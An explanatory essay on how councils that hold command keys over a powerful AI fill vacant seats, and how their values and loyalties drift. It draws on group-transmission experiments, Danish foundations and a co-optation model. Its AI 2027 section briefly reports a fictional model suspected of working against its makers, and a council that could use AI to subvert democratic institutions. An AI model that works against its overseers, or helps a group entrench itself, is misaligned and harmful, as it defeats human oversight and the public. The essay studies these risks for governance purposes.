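# How councils that hold authority over an AI replace their members, and how their values drift

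## What a succession rule decides when a council controls an AI

A key-holding council is a small body in which a set number of members must act together to direct, change or stop an AI. Command is spread over several people because one person who commands a very capable AI may have far too much power. Members die and resign, and sometimes their colleagues remove them. A succession rule sets out who fills a vacant seat, by what procedure and by when, and over a few decades it largely determines whom the AI serves.

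Suppose one member of a five-person council that controls an AI dies. Each member has a key, any four keys together direct the AI, and a written mandate states the purpose the council is meant to serve.

Four members remain, and the command threshold (the number who must agree to direct the AI) is still four. Each survivor can now veto an order, which took two members before the death. If a second member dies before anyone fills the first seat, nobody can direct the AI. The designers could instead set the threshold as a fraction, say four-fifths of the living members, rounded up. The surviving members could then always direct the AI if they agreed, but the council could legally shrink to one person with full command. Whatever its threshold, a council that nobody refills must end up either unable to direct the AI or with one person in full command.

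So the rule has to settle at least the following:

- who may nominate a successor, and who votes;
- whether the leaver has a say, as a resigning member easily could, and a dying one too if the council honours a written nomination;
- how long the seat may stay empty;
- what happens to the dead member's key;
- what happens if the deadline passes and nobody has won the seat;
- who may amend the rule itself.

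*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about AI agents that hold and trade assets on a blockchain, considers what happens when the owners of such agents die. The owners' keys keep working, because they don't expire and the network cannot detect a death. A council's keys would behave the same way unless the designers built in something else. Whoever found a dead member's key could join three living members and direct the AI over the objection of the fourth. The council therefore needs a way to cancel old keys and issue new ones, and the people who run that process have nearly the power to appoint members. The paper proposes a software will that passes the agent to a named heir or, if no heir remains, to a community vote. For a council, this would remove the delay in replacing a dead member, but a forged proof of death could unseat a living one.

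Ordinary law only partly solves the problem of a seat that nobody fills. According to the official comments on South Carolina's nonprofit law, in the South Carolina House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives*, directors stay in office until their successors take over. That works when a term ends, but not when a member dies. A council could then leave the seat empty, let an outsider choose the new member, or leave the AI running on its last instructions. If the AI does important work, the last option is as much a policy as any other, even though it sounds cautious. Members who like the current instructions could keep them in place by rejecting every candidate.

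OpenJurist's *36 USC 210104* reproduces a federal statute that creates a board of trustees and lets the board adopt and amend its own regulations for selecting successors. A council with a clause like that could change whatever succession rule it started with, for example by replacing elections with a rule that lets members name their own children.

Suppose the five members serve ten-year terms, staggered so that a seat opens every two years, and nobody serves twice. By year four, newcomers hold two seats and can block any order. By year eight, they hold four and can direct the AI over the last founder's objection. In year ten a generation is complete, meaning that every seat has changed hands once.

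### The four rules

Under **co-optation**, sitting members nominate and agree on a new member, and the departing member may take part. For example, one of the five who knows she is ill can propose a successor, persuade the others and be present when they agree.

**Election by the remaining members** means a formal ballot on the vacant seat, with a stated threshold, in which the departed member has no vote. Here the four survivors vote, and the rule fixes beforehand whether three votes are enough or the choice must be unanimous. (This refill threshold need not match the command threshold.)

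With **outside appointment**, a person or body outside the council, called the appointing authority, chooses the new member. The authority might be a head of state, a court or a legislature. The remaining members may advise on the choice but do not make it.

**Hereditary designation** passes a seat to a relative or heir of its holder, either by a fixed order, such as eldest child first, or by the holder's choice. The surviving members do not choose here either. If the holder picks the heir, one person decides who gets a key.

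In both co-optation and election, the council picks its own new members. The two methods differ in whether the departing member can help choose and whether votes must be counted. A member who helps pick her replacement extends her influence past her departure. An informal agreement may hide how many members had doubts, whereas a ballot with a threshold shows how many objectors it takes to block a candidate.

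Lawyers commonly use the term "self-perpetuating" for both co-optation and formal election by a body's own members. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, most American nonprofit boards are self-perpetuating, meaning that the board elects new members or re-elects the old ones. Some other nonprofits have a separate voting membership that elects the board. The definition in Ontario is similar. According to *Self-perpetuating boards*, from the legal-information site CLEO, a nonprofit there has a self-perpetuating board when its directors are all members of the organisation and it has no other members. A council is therefore self-perpetuating if its own members choose its future members by either method. Nonprofit Law Blog notes that state laws generally let directors vote for themselves, so common practice is looser than election by the remaining members as defined above.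 A council that allowed this could go a long time without a real vacancy.

Choosing its own members does not make a council independent. Independence depends on the members' ties to the people they oversee or to anyone who might pressure them, such as salaries, shares, instructions or the threat of dismissal. An American federal judge is independent in this sense, although the President nominates her and the Senate confirms her. A family firm's board may choose all its own members and consist entirely of the firm's employees, in which case it is self-perpetuating but not independent. A founder who wants a council free of outside pressure may make it self-perpetuating, but a council can have either property without the other.

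### Authority over an AI and over the company that makes it

A council can have authority over an AI itself or over the AI's developer. In the first case, the AI treats the council's orders as final, and nobody can change its goals without the council's consent. In the second, the council can dismiss the chief executive or refuse a budget, but it can influence the AI only through managers and engineers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, has this second kind of authority.

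*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, concerns AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks. Whoever builds such a system must decide what to align it to, and the most obvious answer is to give the project's governing board authority over the AI. The board would have the final say on unclear points in the AI's written principles and on any changes to them. But nobody designed corporate governance to control political power, and Forethought warns that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

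A board can fill every seat well for thirty years and still lose control if the AI has come to obey somebody else. If the AI does obey the board, a bad appointee who holds a working key needs only enough like-minded colleagues to act. That makes a bad appointment more dangerous than it would be on a company board, where employees have to carry out bad decisions and some of them may refuse or talk to the press.

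A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), comes close to the five-key council. It proposes a joint project with nine founding countries, led by the United States. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to act together to unlock them. The datacentres would also have kill switches that the leadership of every founding country could access. Both measures are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project.

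The key-holders in this plan are states. States rarely cease to exist, so the plan needs no rule for replacing one that does. But control of each key passes to whoever next governs the country, through that country's own politics, and the other eight states have no say. The draft treaty is also temporary and requires definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. A council that dissolved on schedule might not last a full generation. Forethought presents all of this as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

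### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

The best-known picture of a council with authority over an AI comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a careful, month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer the story as a forecast and say they do not recommend either of its two endings. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

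In the story, a leaked memo reveals in October 2027 that OpenBrain's latest model may be working against its makers. The government amends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several officials. At this stage the committee has authority over the developer. In the more hopeful ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, but OpenBrain does not shut off the suspect model immediately.

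In November, the President merges the leading rival projects into OpenBrain, and their chiefs join the new power structure. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that orders the committee has formally approved outrank those of individual project leaders, which puts the committee at the top of the AI's chain of command.

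In *AI 2027*, the council's members get their seats through bargaining. The first members join through a contract between a government and a company, and the later ones through the merger. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. *AI 2027* contains no rule for vacancies, terms or successors.

Without a succession rule, an election or a death could leave it unclear who has a vote on the council. The Vice President wins the election of November 2028. If the President's seat belongs to his office, it passes to the winner. If it belongs to him personally, he keeps his vote after he leaves the White House, and the new President may have none. Replacing the executives from the merged rivals is harder, because they got their seats through a one-time deal and no one has an obvious right to name their successors.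 After a member dies, "full committee" could mean every seat or every living member. If it means every seat, a single vacancy blocks any change to the AI's goals.

The scenario considers one way for seats to become vacant, a purge. According to the scenario, the committee would eventually have to either hand its power to democratic institutions or use the AI to subvert them, perhaps after a struggle in which some members throw out others. If the winners chose to keep power, they could probably do so indefinitely. A succession rule would not by itself prevent this, but it would at least establish whether the winners of a purge may also choose the replacements.

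### Why a bad appointment may be harder to undo

The case for treating council seats as special depends on a future AI being so obedient, and so much more capable than anything outside the council's control, that no court, electorate or rival could overrule the people who command it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that frontier AI today has no single centre of control. Such an AI may never exist. For instance, developers might train the AI to obey the law even against the council's orders, so that courts could still overrule the council.

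If a council does control an AI, the usual checks on a bad ruler weaken. *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators today depend on other people to keep their power. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to obey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition and hold on to the same values. A regime could even save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that the workforce never changed its allegiance. The people at the top would still grow old, so replacing them could become one of the few remaining ways for the regime's values to change, for better or worse.

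Ordinary boards can escape correction too. *Members as Monitors*, a legal study of American nonprofits, argues that existing stakeholders lack either the means or the incentive to hold directors to account. But a badly run charity can still lose its donors and staff, and another charity can take over its work. The hypothetical council faces nothing comparable, so it is probably much harder to correct than an ordinary board.

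The choice of members also affects whether outsiders keep any influence. In *AI 2027*, Congress can do little against a committee with every AI behind it, but it regains real influence if the committee splits, because the AIs then no longer all serve one side. Similarly, four of the five key-holders must agree to command the AI, so two dissenters can prevent its use against a legislature or a court. That protection is lost once a succession rule fills four seats with people who think alike, even if each appointment looked reasonable at the time.

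## What counts as drift in values or loyalties

Value drift is a change over time in what a council would have the AI do. Loyalty drift is a change in whose interests the members serve, even if their stated values stay the same. Either can happen without the other, and the council's minutes may look much the same in both cases.

Suppose the five-member council's mandate is to use the AI to protect human health. Ana joined believing, as the founders did, that this meant curing diseases of the body. After some years she comes to think that depression does at least as much harm as cancer, and she votes to move a third of the AI's work to mental illness. Her change of view is value drift. She gains nothing from it and explains her reasons to her colleagues.

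Ben still reads the mandate as the founders did. But a drug company has promised him a well-paid job when his term ends, and he now votes for whatever research the company is best placed to sell. This is loyalty drift, even though each of his votes fits the mandate because the research concerns real diseases. A good argument about the meaning of "health" might bring Ana back to her old view, whereas Ben would change his vote if the company sold its cancer business and moved into diabetes.

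A party or a family can take the place of the employer. Suppose the AI has designed a vaccine, and two members vote to hold it back until December. One thinks the trials were too short. The other belongs to the opposition party and doesn't want the government to have a success before the November election. Their votes will probably differ only when the second member's party is in office.

In practice, one kind of drift can cause the other, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Ben's loyalty doesn't affect the orders the AI receives as long as the company and the patients want the same research. Once they want different research and enough members vote as Ben does, the council directs the AI differently, and loyalty drift has produced value drift. Ben may also persuade himself that the diseases the company wants studied are the most urgent, and then it would be hard for him or his colleagues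 to tell which kind of drift had occurred.

Loss of competence is different from drift in values or loyalties. Clara has the values and loyalties she joined with, but she can no longer follow the technical briefings, and she approves an order that slows the research she cares about. If someone explained the result, she would want to change her vote, whereas Ana and Ben would not. Clara is still a danger to the council, because whoever writes the briefings can steer her. Clearer briefings or a retirement age would deal with that problem, but clearer briefings would only help Ben serve the company better.

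### Three routes

A council can drift because new members replace old ones, because members' values or loyalties change after they join, or because circumstances change while its mandate stays the same. The succession rule directly governs only the choice of members.

That choice can also work against drift. Zucker's *Institutional Theories of Organization* (1987) describes a study of law firms by Pamela Tolbert. Firms that took more of their new members from the law school their older associates had attended relied less on formal reviews and training to shape them. Hiring people like the present staff apparently reduces the need to shape them afterwards.

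Members' values also change after they join. Members listen to colleagues, staff and lobbyists, and on this council they would also listen to the AI. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, single out Theodore Newcomb's research at Bennington, a new American college where New Deal politics were prominent. The students' norms and values changed while they were there, and Newcomb's team later examined how far those changes had lasted over about twenty years. Whole organisations can change in a similar way. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* cites the sociologist Philip Selznick and his colleagues, who described organisations that took on values often quite different from their original purpose. A succession rule affects this kind of drift only indirectly, for instance if a member who hopes for reappointment tries to please the people who will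 decide on it.

Closing a council to outsiders may not do much to prevent drift. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews a 1955 experiment in which Rose and Felton had groups interpret ink blots. Groups that never exchanged members came up with more new interpretations than groups whose members moved around. This may be because people who moved could simply repeat what they had said in their last group, and interpreting ink blots is different from interpreting a mandate. Still, founders shouldn't assume that a closed council will go on reading its mandate in the same way.

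The third route requires no change in anybody. MacNeil and Sherif call a norm arbitrary to the degree that the conditions in which it formed differ from those its heirs now face. Before the Second World War, American enlisted men addressed an officer in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers taught the habit to the first conscripts with some success. Within about a year of the country's entering the war only a few old-timers still used it, because most soldiers were now civilians who had no such custom at home and might become officers themselves. (New people and new conditions arrived together here, as they often do.)

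Suppose the AI cures most diseases, and the council has to decide whether protecting health includes slowing ageing, a question the founders never considered. If the members redirect the AI to work on ageing, this is value drift by definition, because what the council would have the AI do has changed, even though no member's own values have. The founders would probably be dismayed if the council instead kept the AI working on diseases that hardly anyone still gets, but that would not count as drift.

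With good records, one can estimate how much of a change came from new members. Suppose a council's five members would give 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the AI's work to mental illness, an average of 30. Ten years later, the members at 10 and 20 have left, and their replacements favour 60 and 70 on the day they join. The three who stayed have each moved up by 10 points. The average is now 56. Replacing two members accounts for 20 points of the 26-point rise, and the movement of the other three accounts for 6. A different succession rule could have directly changed only the 20 points. To find out whether the three had changed their minds or were responding to new circumstances, somebody would have to give them an old case again and see whether they decided it the same way.

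### Experiments on groups that replace one member at a time

Psychologists have formed small groups, taught them an odd norm and then replaced the members one by one. Most of these experiments use an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. People who say aloud how far it moved tend to adopt the estimates they hear from others.

In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell used the illusion to study succession. Their groups had two to four members, including one to three confederates, who worked for the experimenters and posed as participants. In one condition three confederates sat with one real participant and said the light had moved 15 or 16 inches. People in groups without confederates settled on about 4 inches. After each round of estimates a confederate left and a new participant came in, so by the fourth round no confederate remained. From then on, a real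 participant left after each round and a new one came in.

The estimates fell sharply towards 4 inches in every condition. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, significant traces of the planted norm lasted for about four or five rounds after the last confederate left, and then the groups' estimates were much like those of groups that never had confederates. Jacobs and Campbell had expected that their strongest conditions might preserve the norm indefinitely, but the number of confederates made little clear difference. They thought the norm decayed partly because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people he learned from.

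The experimenters call each round a generation, but for a council a generation is a full turnover of members, which takes four replacements in a group of four. By that definition, the planted norm lasted a generation or slightly more after the people who planted it had left.

In a game used by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), three men who were forbidden to communicate each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures could reach the target. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced one man at a time until each group had gone through 11 rounds. Groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy. Groups with a complicated one had switched to something easier by the fourth round, the first without any original member, even though the experimenters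 taught the assigned procedure to every newcomer. That instruction has roughly the same status as a mandate that each new council member reads on the first day, and in this game it wasn't enough to preserve a procedure that people found awkward.

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that nobody could believe the norm Jacobs and Campbell had planted. Estimates in groups without confederates ranged over about 7 inches, but Jacobs and Campbell's confederates had kept theirs within a single inch. So MacNeil and Sherif ran groups of four high-school boys, strangers to one another, and gave the confederates a 7-inch range. The planted estimates centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. The three confederates left one at a time, and the groups then went through eight rounds without any.

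| Round without confederates | 12-inch groups: average estimate | 12-inch groups: share within planted range | 18-inch groups: average estimate | 18-inch groups: share within planted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 in | 91% | 15.9 in | 63% |
| 2 | 10.6 in | 83% | 13.1 in | 28% |
| 4 | 9.9 in | 72% | 8.2 in | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 in | 37% | 7.0 in | 1% |
| 8 | 7.3 in | 27% | 6.5 in | 2% |

Groups that never had confederates averaged between about 4 and 6 inches throughout. If the longest-serving boy left each time, nobody in the fourth of these rounds had ever heard a confederate speak. Yet 72 per cent of the 12-inch groups' estimates in that round still fell within the planted range, so boys who had never met the confederates were passing on most of their norm. In the 18-inch groups the norm had practically vanished by then, and from that round on they gave even lower estimates than the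 12-inch groups. I would not conclude much from this reversal, because there were only two groups of each kind and the differences were no longer statistically significant by the eighth round.

Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, repeated Jacobs and Campbell's experiment but varied the setting instead of the norm. When the instructions stressed membership of an organisation, newcomers copied the planted norm much more faithfully. In more institutional settings, judgments were more uniform from one round to the next, lasted longer and better resisted attempts to change them. In her later review, Zucker argues that a practice takes hold more readily when it belongs to a formal position that stays the same whoever occupies it. A council seat is such a position, so the light experiments without the organisational instructions may overstate how quickly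 a council would drift from its founders' norms.

How predecessors pass on what they know seems to matter too. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs of players had to choose the same option out of two, and each option favoured a different player. Pairs who received advice and the reasons for it from their predecessors settled into long, stable conventions, with occasional short bursts of change. Pairs who saw only the record of earlier choices and payoffs kept fluctuating.

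### From lights and numbers to moral values

The experimenters supplied each group's newcomers without regard to how far they thought the light moved. The experiments therefore measure how well a group can teach its norm to more or less random outsiders. They leave out the selection of members, which is the one route that a succession rule directly governs. A self-perpetuating council could look for people who already share its norm, as if these groups had recruited people who already thought the light moved 15 inches.

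The participants also had no stake in the answer. MacNeil and Sherif concede that their task is far from politics or religion, where attitudes may persist for generations after they stop making sense. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary tradition, so a belief that lasts must have some value of its own. English spelling is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. MacNeil and Sherif point out that it owes much to Norman-French scribes who wrote down English sounds by French conventions, and that it has survived many attempts to reform it.

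The pull of what newcomers would have thought anyway probably does carry over. Zucker reports a similar finding from real organisations: those that champion "precarious" values, which few people share, are more likely to have their goals subverted. A council can use a fairly loose succession rule if most educated people already accept its mandate. If the mandate strikes most people as strange, the council will need to select its members carefully and may still lose them to the second route.

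The experiments don't provide a usable estimate of how many years a mandate would last. A round took minutes, while a council member might serve for ten years with access to the mandate, the staff and the world's newspapers.

### The argument that drift is bad

Much of the worry about drift seems to rest on an argument like this:

1. The founders' values are good, or at least better than the values likely to replace them.
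2. Change is undirected, so a departure from good values will usually be a change for the worse.
3. Errors cannot be undone, because nobody outside the council can overrule it.

Therefore the council should keep the founders' values for as long as it can.

The first premise depends on who the founders are. Zucker notes that sociologists deplore the displacement of goals that served the public, but would probably think better of it if the organisation's original goal had been to pollute a river. In *AI 2027*, for instance, nobody picks the members of the Oversight Committee for their moral judgment. Even admirable founders share the blind spots of their time. A council set up in 1800 by unusually decent men would probably have seen nothing wrong with denying women the vote, and a rule that perfectly preserved its values would have preserved that view.

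A defender can still rely on the comparative half of the premise, that the founders, whatever their faults, are better than the people who would otherwise capture the seats. That is fair, but it mostly supports guarding against people like Ben. It gives much less reason to stop Ana, who still shares the mandate's purpose but disagrees about what it requires.

The second premise looks false as it stands. The light groups moved steadily towards the estimate newcomers would have given alone, and the number groups moved towards easier procedures. Mesoudi and Whiten report the same tendency in experiments where one person retells a story to the next. English participants who passed on folk tales from other cultures dropped the supernatural parts or replaced them with familiar events, and in later studies the material drifted towards gender stereotypes that people already held. But change in a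 consistent direction isn't necessarily improvement, since loyalties also drift in a direction, towards whoever can offer members the most.

Successors do sometimes improve on what they inherit. Caldwell and Millen had groups build paper aeroplanes or towers of spaghetti and modelling clay, and replaced the builders one at a time. Later planes flew further and later towers stood taller. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that a different person made each attempt and that everyone had the same amount of time, so longer practice by any one builder cannot explain the gain. (Mesoudi and Whiten caution that nobody tested whether one person working alone for as long would have done equally well.)

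Builders can see at once whether a tower is tall. When experimenters measured the towers only after five minutes and a stability test, builders had more trouble predicting whether a new design would score well. They copied their predecessors more, and there was only very weak evidence of improvement from one builder to the next. A council's moral decisions are much more like the delayed version. It may take thirty years to learn whether an order to the AI was wise, and people may still disagree then. So the case for trusting successors to correct founders is weakest on the questions that matter most, though founders have no better feedback on those questions.

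The third premise is plausible for a council that really controls a very capable AI, but it applies to the founders' mistakes as much as to their successors'. If nobody can undo an error, an AI trained to hold every later council to the founders' intentions would make the founders' errors permanent too. So irreversibility supports caution about orders that cannot be taken back, whoever gives them. A council could require all five members to agree to such orders and still let its reading of the mandate change.

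The argument is therefore fairly strong against loyalty drift and irreversible acts, but it is weak against value drift in general unless one already has good reason to trust these founders more than their successors.

### Telling correction from drift

If some changes are corrections, the council needs a way to recognise them, and it could ask whether a change follows the facts. In an experiment by Baum and colleagues, groups of four chose between two kinds of anagram, one with a small immediate payment and one with a larger payment followed by a wait. The larger payment was the better deal only when the wait was short. The groups gradually converged on the better choice and taught it to newcomers, though Mesoudi and Whiten note that some of what they told the newcomers was inaccurate. Since the experimenters could reverse which choice was better by changing the wait, the tradition probably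 followed the payoffs. Ana could do something similar by saying in advance what evidence about depression would make her change her vote back. Ben could make the same promise, but he actually responds to the company's business plan.

Agreement among newcomers is weaker evidence than it looks. Groups without confederates settled on similar estimates of how far the light moved, and each might have taken the others' agreement as confirmation, but the light never moved. The groups whose estimates dropped from 15 inches to 4 got closer to the truth but still shared the illusion of movement. Similarly, five new members who independently reject a founder's view may have found his mistake, or they may all have absorbed the prevailing opinion of their time.

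The council could also ask whether the founders would accept the change for their own reasons if they knew what the members now know. This test works well when circumstances have changed. Founders who wanted people to be healthy, for example, would presumably not insist on research into a disease that no longer exists. But it works badly for the founders' deepest mistakes, because the founders would use those same reasons to defend them. Founders in 1800 might have listened to every argument for women's suffrage and still opposed it.

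In those cases, the better judges may be the people the decision affects, especially those who had no part in choosing the council and gain nothing from pleasing it. They can be wrong too, so their approval doesn't prove that a change is right. But Ben will find it hard to get their approval if patients can see which company profits, and Ana should be able to get it if she is right about depression.

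## Co-optation: sitting members choose the newcomers

Under co-optation, a council's existing members choose its new ones. The number who must agree varies between councils, but whoever proposes the candidate usually has the most influence. For example, *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) points out that shareholders in American companies have the right to vote on directors but almost always elect everyone on the list the company sends them.

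In the simplest form of co-optation, a departing member names a successor and the others agree. Suppose Ben, who votes for whatever suits a drug company, names one of the company's former lawyers. His colleagues could refuse, but it is awkward to turn down a colleague's parting request, and each of them may want the same favour later. If they always give way, each holder of Ben's seat picks the next, and the company could keep its vote long after he has gone. One advantage of the custom is that a bloc of three on a five-seat council can't use its majority to take the other two seats, because the members who hold those seats name their own successors.

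A council can instead ask a committee to propose candidates. The other members then see only the names the committee proposes, so two people who sit on it for years may shape the council more than anyone else. The choice of candidates also depends on whether the person the body oversees sits on the committee. Coles and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Shivdasani and Yermack, who found that chief executives who helped choose directors tended to appoint fewer independent outsiders and more people with ties to the company.

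In a third method, the chair consults the members and then chooses. If she speaks to each member in private, only she knows what they all said, and she can report broad support for a candidate whom two of them dislike. She may also consult outsiders, much as the trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors consult the company about new trustees. On a five-member council with staggered ten-year terms, the other four seats all change hands during her own term, so by the end of it she would have chosen all her colleagues.

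### The case for letting members choose

Sitting members know the work. They have seen which colleagues actually read the technical briefings, and they will have to work with whoever they choose. A minister or judge outside the council who fills a seat has to rely on candidates' references and reputation.

Co-optation also protects a council from outsiders who want to take it over. Suppose a country's president filled the council's five seats, one of which fell vacant every two years. A party that held the presidency for eight years could fill four of them, enough to direct the AI. If the members chose their own successors, the party would have to win over a majority of them at every vacancy, including members with good reason to distrust it. It could still try bribery or threats, but winning an election would not by itself give it the seats.

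This argument is strong when the present members are trustworthy and the most likely threat comes from outside. But the same barrier also protects a bad majority once it has formed, because nobody outside can vote its members out or appoint enough new ones to outnumber them.

### Danish industrial foundations

Denmark has tried self-perpetuating boards on a large scale. Industrial foundations, nonprofit bodies that hold a controlling stake in a business, control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). Founders typically give their shares irrevocably to the foundation near the end of their working lives and choose its first board. After that, the board generally elects its own members. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial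 foundations live forever* reports that Denmark has more than 1,300 foundations, of which about 400 are economically significant because they own companies.

Companies controlled by these boards seem to do at least as well as others, although standard economic theory predicts that the boards will do badly. The directors receive a fixed fee whether or not the company makes money, and only the board itself can remove them. Foundations that control listed companies pay their directors about a third of what listed companies pay theirs. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, looked at the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations performed slightly better than the rest. Hansmann and Thomsen review the earlier studies and conclude more cautiously that foundation-owned companies are on average roughly as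 profitable as comparable companies with ordinary investors.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) report in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* that foundation-owned companies also last longer, have more stable ownership, borrow less and replace their managers less often. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that employees and other partners can trust a company's promises more when its owner will still be there to face the consequences of breaking them.

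It is hard to tell how much of this comes from how the boards choose their members. In several industries the foundation-owned companies are much larger than the largest investor-owned ones, so Hansmann and Thomsen think a well-controlled comparison is difficult with Danish data. Founders also have little reason to set up a foundation for a company that is about to fail, so the foundations probably started with better-than-average companies. The law and the charters also create some of the stability directly. Most charters require the foundation to keep a majority of the company, and a foundation whose purpose is still valid cannot dissolve itself unless it goes bankrupt.

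The foundations also use different succession rules. Some must reserve a seat for a descendant of the founder or let an outside organisation fill one. The Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882, is one of the best-known long-lived industrial foundations. An outside body, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, appoints its entire board.

Hansmann and Thomsen avoid some of these problems by comparing foundations with one another. For 110 companies and their parent foundations, they built an index of how far the governance structure encourages directors to focus on the company's performance, as its founder would have. Companies whose foundations scored higher performed better. There are two explanations, which their data cannot clearly separate. One is that these boards are harder for the company's managers to capture. The other is that directors come to identify with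 their role as stand-ins for the founder. Hansmann and Thomsen find the second more promising as an account of why foundation-owned companies do so well.

If the second explanation is right, it is encouraging for co-optation, because people who never stood to profit from a company, many of whom never met its founder, would be adopting his purpose as their own. But his purpose was mainly for the business to succeed, which directors can check in the accounts every year. A council whose mandate is to protect human health has no equivalent check. Foundation boards also face competitors and a government regulator, whereas a council that controls a very capable AI might face neither.

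Foundations replace managers less often, perhaps because their boards are patient with good managers who have a bad year, or perhaps because they are too lenient with bad ones. In other countries, most visibly the Netherlands, managers have used foundation ownership to entrench themselves. The choice of board members is central because, as IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* warns, a foundation's commitment to efficiency ultimately depends on the individuals who serve.

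### When a majority passes over the better candidate

Moisson and Tirole's *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (2026), a new version of their *Cooptation* (2019), models how members choose between two candidates when they value ability but also prefer people like themselves (homophily). The members vote by simple majority, so the model applies to formal elections as well as to looser kinds of co-optation.

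Suppose the council has six seats instead of five, so that five members vote on each vacancy and can't tie. The members belong to two blocs, which might be political parties, circles of friends or groups that read the mandate differently. Each vacancy has two candidates, one from each bloc, and everyone can see how able they are. A member gains a benefit *s* from a new colleague who is able rather than mediocre, and a smaller benefit *b* from one who belongs to the member's own bloc. A member who cared only about the present vacancy would therefore always choose the abler candidate, and would choose by bloc only when the two were equally able.

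But members also think about future vacancies. Say the larger bloc has three of the five votes, and the other bloc's candidate is better. If the larger bloc chooses its own mediocre candidate, it has four of the six seats and will still have at least three of the five votes whoever leaves next. If it chooses the better candidate, each bloc has three seats. The next departure is random, so there is an even chance that the larger bloc loses its majority. The other bloc would then win every tie until control changed hands again.

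The larger bloc passes over the better candidate when

*s* − *b* < δ × ⅖ × (*V*₄ − *V*₂).

The left side is what a member gives up now by taking the worse candidate. On the right, *V*₄ is the value to that member of all future appointments if his bloc has four of the five votes at the next vacancy, and *V*₂ is their value if it has two. The weight δ reflects both how much he cares about the future and how likely he is to have left the council by then.

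The fraction comes from counting his colleagues. If his bloc picks its own candidate, two of his five colleagues will belong to the other bloc, so there is a two-in-five chance that one of them leaves next and his bloc has four votes. If it picks the abler candidate, two of the five will belong to his own bloc, so there is a two-in-five chance that one of them leaves next and his bloc has two votes. Otherwise his bloc has three votes whichever candidate it picked, so those cases cancel out.

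Suppose, for illustration, that each bloc has a one-in-four chance of fielding the better candidate, and that the two candidates are equally good the rest of the time. Suppose also that members who are still on the council care 96 per cent as much about the next vacancy as about this one. Under Moisson and Tirole's equations for six seats, a bloc with three votes then rejects a better candidate from the other bloc if ability is worth less than about 1.55 times as much as belonging to the bloc. If members care only 60 per cent as much about the next vacancy, that threshold falls to about 1.18. Moisson and Tirole show more generally that patience encourages entrenchment, so founders who give members long terms to make them far-sighted might also make them cling to control.

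Trust matters too. For some values above the threshold, a bloc will take the better candidate if it expects the other bloc to be equally fair after gaining control, but not if it expects to be shut out.

A bloc with four of the five votes can accept an able outsider and still be sure of three votes next time, so it takes the better candidate. In the basic model, only the narrowest majorities discriminate. As evidence, Moisson and Tirole cite research by Bagues and colleagues on scientific committees in Italy and Spain, where male evaluators became less favourable to female candidates after a woman joined the committee. That fits the model, although the men may have had other reasons.

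### What the model implies for a council over an AI

If a bloc with a one-vote majority among the founders always protects that majority when choosing newcomers, it can stay in charge indefinitely, even after every seat has changed hands several times. Co-optation can therefore preserve for generations whatever the majority has in common. That could be party membership, which would keep the council under one party's control, or a sincere commitment to the mandate, which the founders would welcome. Moisson and Tirole accept that entrenchment isn't always harmful.

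Fair-minded blocs are at a disadvantage. Moisson and Tirole consider two blocs that differ in how much they prefer their own kind. If they differ enough, then for some values of *s* the fairer bloc takes the better candidate even when that puts its majority at risk, while the more clannish one does not. Eventually, a run of departures from the fairer bloc gives the clannish one a permanent majority. The clannish bloc ends up in control whichever bloc starts with the majority. This is probably the most worrying result for a council's founders, because the council drifts towards the people least willing to share power even if nobody changes their mind.

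According to Moisson and Tirole's *Organizational Spirals and Spontaneous Affirmative Action* (2020), small differences in an organisation's initial quality or diversity may lead to virtuous or vicious spirals. Founders therefore have reason to choose the first few members with great care, since later members may find it hard to correct poor choices.

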